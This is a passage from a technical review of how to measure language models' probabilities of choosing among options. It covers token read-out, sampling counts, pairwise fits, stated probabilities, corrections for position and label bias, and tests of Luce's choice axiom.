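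However, accuracy depends only on the top option, so these gains don't show that the probabilities of the other options match how often the model would write them. The added opening also changes the text that the model continues, so the measured probabilities describe the model's choices after that opening.

More recent models often keep to the expected tokens, but not always. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues measured the probability outside the valid answers in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024), whose revised version covers ten open-weight models up to late 2025. This probability was at most 2% for dice rolls and 6% to 24% for choices between labels such as "left" and "right". For Mistral Small it was 25% on medical questions, because the model's first token was often a formatting mark to put the diagnosis in bold. The 2024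 results are therefore no longer a general reason to reject label read-out, but a researcher still has to check M and compare the read-out with some complete replies.

### Information below the top option

The smaller probabilities appear to carry information when models grade other models' answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked four models to score or rank answers for which human preferences were known. They compared the most probable score (the mode) with the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities (the mean). The mean agreed with people more often than the mode did in 92 of 120 cases, which covered several formats and test sets, with and without written reasoning.

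In one illustration, the most probable score for each of two short stories is 5, so greedy decoding gives a tie. The means of the model's score distributions are 3.84 and 3.31, which favour the first story.

Nearly all of the mean's improvement over the mode comes from breaking ties in the simplest setting, where the model scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning first. With GPT-4o, the mode produced a tie on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. A tie earns half a point, so breaking the ties this way should add about 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation predicts a gain of 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. The mean would have been right in only about half of the ties if the probabilities below the top were noise.

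Written reasoning narrowed GPT-4o's distributions. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their average standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The researchers used greedy decoding for the reasoning, so the smaller figure measures the spread left after one trace and doesn't include the variation that different traces would add.

### The probability of the whole option text

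When the options are phrases rather than letters, a researcher can compute the probability that the model writes each phrase in full. If option a consists of the tokens a_1 to a_L, this is the product

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, a_{1}, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Mondal and colleagues use this formula for words that span several tokens, such as "depression", which Llama splits into "de" and "pression". *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the same product as a standard measure of a model's confidence in an answer, computed after the model has reasoned.

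Each additional token multiplies an option's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long options tend to lose. A common correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. SGLang, a software framework for running language models, uses this average by default. According to its documentation, even strong models then fail to name the capital of France when the options are "Paris" and "Antidisestablishmentarianism". The model is very unlikely to start the long word, but after the first token or two, the rest is almost certain. Suppose "Paris" is one token with probability 0.3, and the long word has six tokens, the first with probability 0.001 and the others close to 1. The averages are −1.20 for "Paris" and −1.15 for the long word, so the long word wins even though the model is about 300 times less likely to write it.

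SGLang offers two alternatives. One compares only the first tokens, which can favour "Donald Duck" over "Millard Fillmore" as a US president's name because "Donald" is a likely first word. The other subtracts the log-probability each option has without the question, so that common phrases don't score higher merely because they are common. This takes an extra model call.

All three corrections can help pick a correct answer, but they produce scores rather than choice probabilities. Suppose the model writes "tea", a single token, with probability 0.4 and "sparkling water", two tokens, with probability 0.1. The true odds are 4 to 1. Averaging the log-probabilities turns 0.1 into its square root, 0.32, and reduces the odds to about 1.3 to 1. A researcher who treated these as the odds of the model's choices would conclude that it divides its picks far more evenly than it does.

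Different wordings of the same option also split its probability. If the model outputs "tea" with probability 0.2, "a cup of tea" with probability 0.2 and "coffee" with probability 0.3, scoring only the exact words "tea" and "coffee" ranks coffee first, even though tea's total is 0.4. Mondal and colleagues note that a model may report a die roll as "five", or begin with "on one of the faces", when the researcher is looking for "5". Adding up the probabilities of the wordings fixes the problem only if the researcher can list them all, and the list for a phrase can be very long.

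### Access to token probabilities

Both methods need token probabilities, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can get all of them. According to Huang and colleagues, most commercial services return log-probabilities for only the top few tokens. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's API returned up to 20 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, the researchers instead asked each question repeatedly and counted the answers. In a July 2026 study, Jang and colleagues also obtained the top 20 for GPT-4o. These reports cover only some of OpenAI's models and don't show what newer models or other companies provide.

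A list of the twenty most likely tokens is usually long enough to include all four option letters if the model keeps to the format. An option missing from the list still has some probability, which is at most that of the twentieth token. That limit can't be above 0.05 and is usually far smaller. If the researcher enters zero for the missing option and rescales the rest, the results will wrongly imply that the model never chooses it.

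### Repeated answers

Counting answers works even when a model reasons first and the provider returns no token probabilities. The researcher sends the same prompt many times in separate conversations, identifies the option in each reply and divides the counts by the number of replies. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, write the quantity that this estimates as

$$\pi(a) = \sum_{y:\ \varphi(y) = a} P(y)$$

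Here y is a complete reply, P(y) is its probability, and φ is the parser, the rule that assigns a reply to an option. Every wording of tea that the parser recognises counts towards tea, so tea loses no weight when its probability is split among those wordings. Arabi and colleagues also keep invalid replies as a separate outcome, which serves the same purpose as reporting M.

If an option has probability p, the standard error of its share after n independent replies is

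$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 replies, water's share of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.030. Odds are harder to estimate than shares. The standard error of the log-odds between two options is roughly the square root of 1/k_a + 1/k_b, where k_a and k_b are their counts. If tea gets 40 replies and water 10, the standard error is 0.35 nats, so the 95% range for the odds of tea over water runs from about 2 to 1 up to 8 to 1.

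Total variation distance is one way to compare two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. If a perfect sampler draws 100 times from options with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance between the observed frequencies and those probabilities will still be about 0.07 on average. Arabi and colleagues subtract the expected error of a perfect sampler before they judge a model.

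Truncation can remove an option from the counts, and counts also provide little information about the less likely options when one answer dominates. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions in the role of various people, 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question. In 57 of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same, so the counts gave no estimate of how much more likely that answer was than the others.

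For an open-weight model that reasons, a researcher can combine counting with label read-out by generating many reasoning traces, reading the label probabilities at the end of each one and averaging them. This estimates the same final shares as counting, with less sampling error. The improvement is small if nearly all the probability falls on one label after each trace, because the average is then nearly the same as a count. The method also assumes that the label probabilities after a trace match the letters the model goes on to write, which isn't always true.

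### Weights fitted to pairwise choices

A researcher can also offer the options two at a time and look for the Bradley-Terry weights that best explain the results. Let w_ab be the number of times a beats b, and n_ab the number of times the two meet. The log-likelihood of the data, with u = ln v, is

$$\ell = \sum_{a \neq b} w_{ab}\left[u_a - \ln\left(e^{u_a} + e^{u_b}\right)\right]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to each u_a to zero gives

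$$\sum_{b} w_{ab} = \sum_{b} n_{ab}\,\frac{v_a}{v_a + v_b}$$

The best weights are thus the ones that predict each option's total number of wins correctly. Suppose each of the six pairs of drinks meets 100 times and the totals are 204 wins for tea, 178 for coffee, 140 for juice and 78 for water. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 predict these totals to within rounding. A computer finds them by starting with equal weights and repeatedly replacing each one with

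$$v_a \leftarrow \frac{\sum_b w_{ab}}{\sum_b n_{ab}/(v_a + v_b)}$$

The calculation is simpler with token probabilities. If L_ab is the log-odds of a over b and the researcher has L_ab for every pair, the least-squares estimate of u_a is the sum of L_ab over all other options b, divided by the total number of options. This estimate uses the model's exact odds for each pair, including odds too extreme to estimate by counting choices.

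Win counts can't give a finite weight for an option that wins every time, because raising its weight always improves the fit. A common remedy is to add half a win to each option in a pair. If one option never loses, its estimated odds against the other are then 41 to 1 after 20 wins and 401 to 1 after 200, so the estimate depends mainly on how many times the researcher asked.

The fit produces weights even when no weights can explain the choices. If the language model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, all three options have the same number of wins and get equal weights, so the model would look indifferent despite strong preferences in every pair. Researchers therefore have to compare the fitted probabilities with the actual results for each pair.

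Taking only the winning letter from each pair also discards useful information. In the judge study, Wang and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B, ranking without reasoning, agreed with people 58.9% of the time when they combined the two winning letters, and 68.6% of the time when they averaged the letter probabilities before picking a winner.

### One yes/no question per option

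Another method avoids comparison altogether by asking about each option separately: "Would you choose tea? Answer yes or no." The researcher reads the probability of "yes" or counts the answers. A well-known version for factual questions, P(True), shows the model an answer that it has already given and asks whether it is true. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* defines the score as

$$\mathrm{Conf} = P(\text{"True"} \mid x, \hat{y}, p)$$

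where x is the question, ŷ the model's earlier response and p the request to judge it.

The scores for different options don't have to sum to 1, and there is more than one way to turn them into weights. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.90 for tea, 0.85 for coffee, 0.80 for juice and 0.60 for water. Dividing each probability by their total gives weights of 0.29, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.19, which is close to indifference. Doing the same with the odds of "yes" over "no" gives 0.45, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.07 from the same answers.

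Calculating the shares from the odds rather than the raw probabilities has the advantage of correcting for a model's general tendency to say yes, if that tendency adds the same amount to every option's log-odds. All the odds then rise by the same factor, so the shares don't change. But neither calculation shows that a model willing to accept either of two drinks would choose between them in those proportions.

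Because each question mentions only one option, adding juice to the menu can't affect the scores for tea and coffee. The weights satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives by construction, so they can't be used to test it. Yes/no questions can also have first-token problems. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge* gives the example of a model that starts its answer with "As an AI model", so its first token is neither yes nor no.

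### Stated probabilities

When there are many options, asking the model for a probability for every option in a single reply takes the least compute. The researcher checks that the reply names valid options, rescales the numbers to sum to 1 and often averages several replies. The model generates these numbers as ordinary text, so the softmax formula does not guarantee that they match the probabilities with which the model would pick each option.

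Much of the evidence for asking a model to state the distribution comes from opinion surveys, where this method can be the most accurate way to predict how people answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted it because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found that it outperformed both token probabilities and asking a model to write out a series of sampled answers. Jang and colleagues compared it with giving GPT-4o 100 different personas and pooling their answers. On 100 survey questions, the total variation distance from the real American results was 0.22 for the stated distributions and 0.46 for the pooled answers. The stated distributions were still closer on the 25 questions where they did worst, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49.

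The prompt was about a population, so these results show that the model can describe how people differ, but not that it can report its own choice probabilities.

A related technique, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several possible responses with a probability for each. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a program then draws one response at random using those probabilities. Jang and colleagues consider their own prompt to have the same structure, and the two didn't differ significantly on their survey questions (p = 0.14). Verbalized sampling is useful for getting varied output, but because the program makes the final draw, the picks follow the stated weights by construction. They don't show how often the model would pick each response if asked for only one.

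Researchers can also read the token probabilities of a number the model states. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) averaged the five most probable numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The method failed when some of the top five tokens weren't numbers.

Huang and colleagues' airport study is the most detailed study of whether stated distributions are stable. They tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In each prompt, they gave the model a traveller's age and education, a departure airport and the 300 destinations, and asked for probabilities. They sent each prompt up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2.

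The top of the distribution was fairly stable. In 36 of 74 comparisons between repeated replies from Llama models, the five most probable destinations were identical, and Chicago O'Hare stayed in the top five under all 15 orderings of the airport list. The lower part varied more. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, named 19 destinations in its first reply and 32 across 20 replies, while Llama 3.1 8B named 29 and then 100. The main model placed between 37% and 40% of its stated probability outside the top five, so this instability affected a substantial part of the distribution. The same pattern appeared for restaurants and household products.

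The long tail did not come mainly from sampling noise, since the main model still produced 27 destinations for the Indianapolis traveller under greedy decoding (temperature zero). Temperature affects the choice of the tokens that state the probabilities, so setting it to zero doesn't turn a stated 20% into 100%.

Stated preferences differed widely between models. The 70B and 405B Llama models had the same most probable destination for only 6 of 20 traveller profiles, and the 70B and 8B models for only 1. Huang and colleagues measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 0.69. It was between 0.36 and 0.50 for pairs of Llama models, and between 0.13 and 0.33 when they changed the traveller or the departure airport.

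The study concludes that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. The evidence for this is clear when the 8B model is compared with the two larger ones. However, the uncertainty range for the difference between the 70B and 405B models overlaps with those of the largest prompt effects. The study has no human data on the same choices, so it can't show which model's distribution is more realistic.

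### How far the methods agree

For a one-token answer sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, the probabilities of the option labels and the frequencies from repeated sampling must agree. None of the studies above runs all six methods on the same set of options, but some compare two or three. The largest disagreement is between stated probabilities and actual picks.

Before their main experiment, Huang and colleagues ran a pilot with Llama 3.3 70B about a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At each of two temperatures, they asked the model 300 times to name a single destination and, separately, asked it about 20 times for probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and 4 bits corresponds to 16 equally likely options.

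| Method | Temperature | Destinations | Entropy in bits | Share of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single picks | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Single picks | 1.0 | 2 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.2 | 35 | 3.97 | 0.58 |
| Stated probabilities | 1.0 | 34 | 4.25 | 0.46 |

Even at temperature 1, the model picked O'Hare 97% of the time and Midway, Chicago's other airport, the rest of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that repeated picks fail to capture the distribution, so they use stated probabilities instead. A study of what the model chooses should draw the opposite conclusion, because the picks are the choices and the stated probabilities predict them badly. Part of the gap between the two may come from the questions. Someone who knows that travellers go to 35 places can still sensibly name the most popular one every time when asked for a single destination. The pilot covers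 only one model and one departure city, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

Jang and colleagues found a similar gap on survey questions. The total variation distance between a model's pooled persona answers and its own stated distribution was 0.51 for Qwen3 8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5 7B. Varying the option order, the wording and the position of the persona in the prompt reduced these distances to 0.29 and 0.38. These answers are pooled across prompts, so the closer match doesn't mean the model became less certain within any one prompt.

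Mondal and colleagues (first version 2024) show that a model can answer a question about a probability correctly without its next token reflecting that answer. They gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics implying that a hospital worker had about a 15% chance of burnout, 11% of anxiety and 5% of depression. When asked for the probability of anxiety, the model chose 11% from five options with near-certainty. When it had to complete a sentence naming the worker's most likely condition, it gave anxiety a probability of 99%. It then worked out the correct figures for all three conditions and still concluded that anxiety was the most likely. The experiment doesn't compare two full distributions over the conditions, because the multiple-choice question asked for only one of the three probabilities.

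In research on confidence in factual answers, neither stated nor token probabilities are better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that favour each, and finds that the better method can change with the measure of success even when the answers stay the same. The choice of measure matters for option weights too. If one method gives the four drinks 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and another gives 0.42, 0.32, 0.25 and 0.01, the rankings are the same and the total variation distance is only 0.09. Yet the odds of tea over water are 4 to 1 by the first method and 42 to 1 by the second.

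## How should an experiment separate preference from position, label and noise?

Every way of measuring option weights needs a prompt, and a prompt that lists options gives each one a place and usually a letter. If a model picks tea, the reason may be the drink, its place at the top of the list or the letter A, and an identical second call may produce another answer. An experiment can tell these causes apart only if it varies them independently. For the four drinks, a complete design looks like this:

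| Prompts | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair, in both orders and with the letters both ways round | 24 | Odds between two options |
| The full menu, in all 24 orders with four arrangements of the letters | 96 | Odds between the same options in a larger menu |
| Placebos: two or four identical drinks | 24 | Effects of place and letter alone |
| The same 144 prompts, repeated unchanged | 60 runs each | Noise between identical calls |

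The placebos offer identical options, such as tea against tea, with two arrangements of the letters for two cups and four arrangements for four cups. An open-weight model needs one pass per prompt, but a model that returns only answers needs 8,640 separate calls.

### Choosing contested pairs

The experiment needs options between which the model's pair choices are mixed. Suppose tea beats each of three other drinks in 999 of 1,000 two-option questions. Luce's choice axiom then predicts that the model will pick tea from the full menu 99.7% of the time, while a model that always picks its favourite from a larger menu would pick tea 100% of the time. These predictions are too close to distinguish easily. If the pair choices instead imply weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, with tea weighted highest, the two predictions are 40% and 100%.

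Contested pairs also provide more information per call. Buchanan and Foster show that the information an answer gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the two options. This is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.16 for an 80–20 pair and about 0.01 for a 99–1 pair, so a 99–1 pair needs about 25 times as many answers as an even pair for the same information. They describe a two-stage design, in which a broad first wave finds roughly where the model is indifferent and a second wave concentrates on menus near that point, but in their own experiment they repeated every menu equally often to keep the models comparable.

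The researcher should estimate the final odds from new answers, not the pilot's, because some pairs will have looked even in the pilot by chance. Near-ties give unreliable estimates of the sensitivity exponent, so odds between about 4 to 3 and 9 to 1 are a reasonable target.

But position can most easily change the choice in contested pairs, so the pairs that are best for comparing the two hypotheses also most need a correction for position. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable while the strength of their preferences changed with the presentation, and that this changed the choice only when the models were nearly indifferent.

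### Why pooled shares mislead

Counterbalancing, or pooling the answers over every order, can make near-certain choices look graded. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a clear case. Six models played a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player (Row) wants to match the other's choice and the other (Column) wants to avoid a match. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, where u is a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000 and k is 2, 4 or 8:

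| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

In equilibrium, each player mixes in the proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain from either choice. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column is indifferent when

$$p\,u + (1-p)\,2u = p\,2u + (1-p)\,u$$

which gives p = 1/2 for every k. The same calculation for Row shows that Column should play Left with probability 1/k. Row's multiplier thus changes Column's equilibrium strategy and leaves Row's alone.

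Foster's prompts labelled the two actions with neutral letters instead of "Top" and "Left". Each game had 12 variants, which combined three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), both ways of assigning each pair to the actions, and both orders of listing the actions. Each of the three open-weight models gave 40 valid replies per variant, and each of the three commercial models gave 10.

When k is 2, swapping the two actions for both players leaves the game unchanged, so Row has no reason to favour either action and the game can serve as a placebo test. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B playing Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Qwen3.8 27B did so in 1,432 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 1,438, and the commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Top came first in half of the prompts, so its pooled share was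 about 50%, as equilibrium requires, even though the models weren't mixing. A Column player who knew the order of Row's list could have earned close to 2u per game, compared with 1.5u in equilibrium.

A simple calculation exposes this. Let p_i be the share of Top in variant i and p̄ the average over all variants. The total variation then splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

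The first part is variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, and the second is variation between prompts. The table applies the formula to Foster's shares for Row at the $100 base prize, when the models answered without reasoning. It also includes a fair coin for comparison.

| Chooser | Pooled share of Top | Part of the variation within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 50% | 100% |
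| Gemma 4 31B, k = 4 | 50% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, k = 2 | 49% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, k = 4 | 67% | 90% |

Gemma chose Top in every reply when Top came first and in none when it came second. Qwen's choices at k = 4 were mixed within most prompts, so its pooled share of 67% describes its behaviour fairly well. Pooled shares don't show this difference, so a study that claims graded choices has to report the shares within each prompt, or at least this split.

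Foster also ran every variant once at temperature zero, where any difference between variants comes from the presentation. A researcher with a small budget could use this as a first check.

### The position correction

To remove the position effect from a pair, Buchanan and Foster present each menu twice, the second time with the two options exchanged. They call the second version the mirror. Let Δu be the log-odds of the option labelled A over the option labelled B. The corrected preference is half the difference between the two presentations:

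$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right]$$

A bonus for being option A adds to both terms, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The preference between the drinks remains because it changes sign when they swap places.

Suppose a model would favor tea over water by 4 to 1 if position had no effect, which is a log-odds of 1.39 nats, and that being option A adds 1.5 nats. With tea as A, the log-odds of A over B are 1.39 + 1.5 = 2.89, and the model picks tea 95% of the time. With water as A, the log-odds of A over B are −1.39 + 1.5 = 0.11, and the model picks tea 47% of the time. Half the difference between the two log-odds is (2.89 − 0.11)/2 = 1.39, which corresponds to the original odds of 4 to 1.

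Averaging the two percentages instead gives 71%, or odds of only 2.4 to 1, which could create a false result. If the full menu has no position effect and the model picks tea over water there at 4 to 1, it obeys Luce's axiom exactly. But the log-odds are 1.39 in the full menu and 0.89 in the uncorrected pair, so the sensitivity exponent comes out as 1.39/0.89, or about 1.6. Because averaging moved the pair's odds closer to even, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the larger menu had sharpened the choices.

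For the full menu, the equivalent correction is to average the log-odds of tea over water across all 24 orders. Each order has a counterpart with tea and water swapped, so any fixed bonus for a position cancels. Buchanan and Foster averaged over all six orders of three portfolios when they trained a model to keep its odds stable. They also penalised differences between the orders, because large errors in opposite directions can still produce a correct average.

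### When the correction fails

The half-difference is correct only if being option A adds the same amount whichever drink is there. If the bonus is α_t for tea and α_w for water, and the preference is δ, the formula gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\delta+\alpha_t)-(-\delta+\alpha_w)\right] = \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_t-\alpha_w)$$

With bonuses of 2.5 for tea and 0.5 for water, the corrected log-odds are 2.39 instead of 1.39, so the odds appear to be 11 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The two presentations can't reveal this error because they give only two numbers for three unknowns, the preference and the two bonuses. The placebos provide a partial check, since the bonus depends on the drink if the first of two teas gains much more than the first of two waters. In that case, the model may not have a single preference apart from position, and the researcher should report the odds for each order.

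The bonus can vary from menu to menu, so measuring it once on a placebo and subtracting it everywhere would also be a mistake. In Foster's game without reasoning and at the $100 base prize, Qwen3.8 showed a strong order effect at k = 2. As Row, it chose Top 86% of the time when Top came first and 12% when it came second, a bonus of about 1.9 nats. At k = 4, the shares were 66% and 68%, so the order effect had disappeared on average. With the same bonus, they would have been about 93% and 23%. Subtracting the k = 2 bonus would therefore have introduced an order effect into data that showed almost none. The half-difference avoids this problem because it compares two presentations of the same menu, so the bonus can differ between menus provided that it is equal in both presentations of each one.

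Counts can also be too one-sided for the correction. At k = 4, Gemma chose the first-listed action 40 times out of 40 in every variant. The log-odds from these counts are infinite in both orders, so half their difference is undefined. The usual remedy of adding half a choice to each action gives 4.39 nats in both orders and a corrected preference of exactly zero, which would look like indifference even if the model had a preference. For example, the true log-odds might have been 10 nats in one order and 6 in the other, which would mean a preference of 88% to 12% once the position effect is removed. Only token probabilities would show such a preference.

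### Letters and slots

The mirror changes an option's position in the list and its letter at the same time, so the correction removes their combined effect without showing which of the two caused it. To find out, the researcher has to change position and letter separately. Models differ in which matters more.

Without reasoning, Nemotron chose the first-listed action in 49.9% of its replies across Foster's games. A researcher who varied only the order would have found no overall bias. But Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its letter was Z than when it was W. Gemma, by contrast, chose the first-listed action 78% of the time.

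*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of slot (an option's place in the list) and letter separately in longer lists. It used 2,521 questions with 2 to 20 options, such as which of 20 requests a bank customer was making, and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. For example, a full shuffle might turn the list "A tea, B coffee, C juice, D water" into "A juice, B tea, C water, D coffee". Moving only the letters leaves the drinks in place and gives "B tea, D coffee, A juice, C water". Moving only the slots keeps each drink with its original letter and gives "C juice, A tea, D water, B coffee".

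The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over five question sets. An epoch is one pass through the training data, in which the options appeared in random order.

| Change to the list | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle, before training | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| Letters only, before training | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| Slots only, before training | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| Full shuffle, after one epoch | 7.1 | 7.4 |
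| Full shuffle, after three epochs | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Sorted Z–A instead of A–Z, after one epoch | 7.2 | 8.5 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the order effect comes mainly from the slots. Results after training support this view. Moving only the letters then changed 5.4% of Gemma's answers and 3.8% of Qwen's, while moving only the slots still changed 8.4% and 6.8%. However, both partial changes put the letters out of alphabetical order, which a full shuffle does not. That unusual format may itself have changed some answers, and could help explain why moving only the slots changed at least as many answers as moving everything.

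Sorting the options alphabetically prevents shuffling from affecting a model's answers, because every shuffled list is put back in the same order. But reversing that order from A–Z to Z–A changes the answers, which shows that sorting still leaves some options in more favorable positions than others.

Most of these questions have a clear correct answer, so the rates probably understate what would happen with contested options. When asked which of two headlines had drawn more clicks, for example, Gemma changed 22% of its answers and Qwen 30% when the headlines were swapped, even after training. The rates also count only changes in the top choice. If a shuffle lowered the probability of tea from 99% to 60%, the test would record no change.

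To save calls, a researcher might rotate the list instead of using every order. With four drinks, four rotations put each drink in each place once. Teng and colleagues averaged the trained models' log-probabilities over all rotations, and a shuffle still changed 2.3% of Gemma's answers and 3.0% of Qwen's. Rotation keeps most drinks next to the same neighbours, so a different starting order produces a different set of lists. Averaging over all 24 orders avoids this problem because any shuffle leads to the same 24 lists. With 20 options there are more than two quintillion orders, so it makes sense to run this test on short menus.

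### Noise between identical calls

Some answers that change when the options are shuffled would have changed anyway. Teng and colleagues tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without reasoning. Its answer changed 1.3% of the time when they sent the same question twice, and 4.7% of the time when they shuffled the options once. For Mercury Decide, a similar product, the figures were 0.7% and 7.6%. Noise could therefore explain about a quarter of Jev's changes after a shuffle and a tenth of Mercury's.

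The noise baseline must repeat each question as many times as the real test varies it. Teng and colleagues also tested many altered versions of each question and recorded whether any of them changed the answer. When they scored 31 identical copies of each question the same way, Jev's answer changed on 5.1% of questions. A researcher who compared such a test with the 1.3% from a single repeat would mistake ordinary noise for an effect.

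For sampled answers, an experiment should test whether the counts differ between prompts by more than sampling alone would produce. Foster used a chi-square test to check whether all 12 variants of a game had the same choice probability. For answers without reasoning at k = 4 and k = 8, the test rejected a common probability in 35 of 36 cases.

Missing answers can also bias the results. In an initial run, Qwen3.8 with reasoning hit its limit of 16,384 tokens in 285 of 3,024 game replies, nearly all at k = 4 and k = 8. Dropping those replies would have removed the longest reasoning from some games but not others. Foster doubled the limit, after which only 7 of 8,648 replies hit it. A researcher comparing pairs with larger menus should report invalid replies separately for each menu size, since larger menus may need longer reasoning.

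### Estimating the exponent

When token probabilities are available, the corrected log-odds for pairs and for the full menu give the sensitivity exponent directly. For counts, it is better to fit all the answers together. One suitable model is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(g_m u_i + \alpha_{m,s(i)} + \lambda_{m,\ell(i)})}{\sum_j \exp(g_m u_j + \alpha_{m,s(j)} + \lambda_{m,\ell(j)})}$$

Here u_i is the value of drink i, s(i) its slot and ℓ(i) its letter. The α terms are slot bonuses and the λ terms are letter bonuses, with separate values for pairs and for the full menu (m). With g set to 1 for pairs, its value for the full menu is the sensitivity exponent. The bonuses are additive in this model, so the researcher should check the model's predictions against the shares in individual prompts.

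Uncertainty estimates have to reflect the number of prompts as well as the number of replies. Foster's 480 replies to one game come from only 12 variants, and replies to the same variant share any bias it has. He therefore treats each variant as a cluster when calculating standard errors. A bootstrap here should likewise resample whole prompts, together with all their replies.

### How many runs

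An option with probability p is missing from n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. If its true share is 0.05, 20 runs miss it entirely 36% of the time. To reduce that risk to 5%, the researcher needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

or 59 runs, which is why the design above uses 60. An option with a share of 0.01 needs 299 runs, and one with a share of 0.001 needs 2,995.

| Runs of one prompt | Chance of missing an option with a 5% share | Largest share consistent with zero picks (95% bound) |
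|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 40 | 13% | 7% |
| 50 | 8% | 6% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |

For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Buchanan and Foster used 20 to 50 runs per menu, depending on the test. That is enough to find a favourite but not to rule out a minority choice. Foster's 40 runs per variant have a similar limit, and his 10 runs per variant for commercial models provide little evidence about rare choices in any one prompt.

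The pooled margin of error understates the uncertainty for each variant. At a share of one half, Foster's 480 replies for a game at one base prize give a pooled margin of about 4.5 percentage points. The margin for a single variant is about 15 points with 40 replies and 31 points with 10.

Estimating the exponent also takes many runs. In the drinks design, the model chooses between tea and water 240 times in two-option questions and answers the full-menu question 5,760 times. If there are no position effects and the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the exponent estimated from those two drinks has a standard error of about 0.12. A true value of 1 would usually produce an estimate between 0.76 and 1.24. Strong position effects would widen that range. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the two-option questions, so extra runs would help most there.

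## Do two options keep their odds when a third is added?

The simplest consequence of Luce's choice axiom is that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. After controlling for position, label and noise, a researcher can test this by asking a model to choose between tea and coffee, then between tea, coffee and juice, and comparing the odds of tea over coffee. The test has to compare prompts with different sets of options because the softmax already fixes those odds within one prompt.

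In tests published in 2026, adding a third option usually changed the odds between the original two, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The top answer changed much less often.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which compares language models' answers to the World Values Survey with people's, reports an unexpected finding that removing one answer can change the odds between two others. Its example is a question about how important family is. With "not at all important" among the answers, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the model might give them 75% and 15%. The odds would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1, although the removed answer had almost no probability. These numbers are hypothetical, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

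### A third portfolio that is worse than both

Buchanan and Foster measured the effect in twelve models that answered without reasoning, seven open-weight and five commercial. A menu might offer two portfolios, one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with 12% and 20%. They then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either, such as 4% and 25%. Because the third portfolio is worse than both, it gives no reason to favour either, unlike the decoy in the headphones example.

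Let D be the log-odds between the two original portfolios in the pair minus their log-odds in the menu of three, after correction for position. The score for one comparison is

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(|D|)}$$

The score is 1 if the odds stay the same, 0.67 if they double or halve, and 0.18 if they change tenfold. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o scored 0.301, Claude 4.5 Haiku 0.498, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.503, GPT-4o mini 0.586 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.802.

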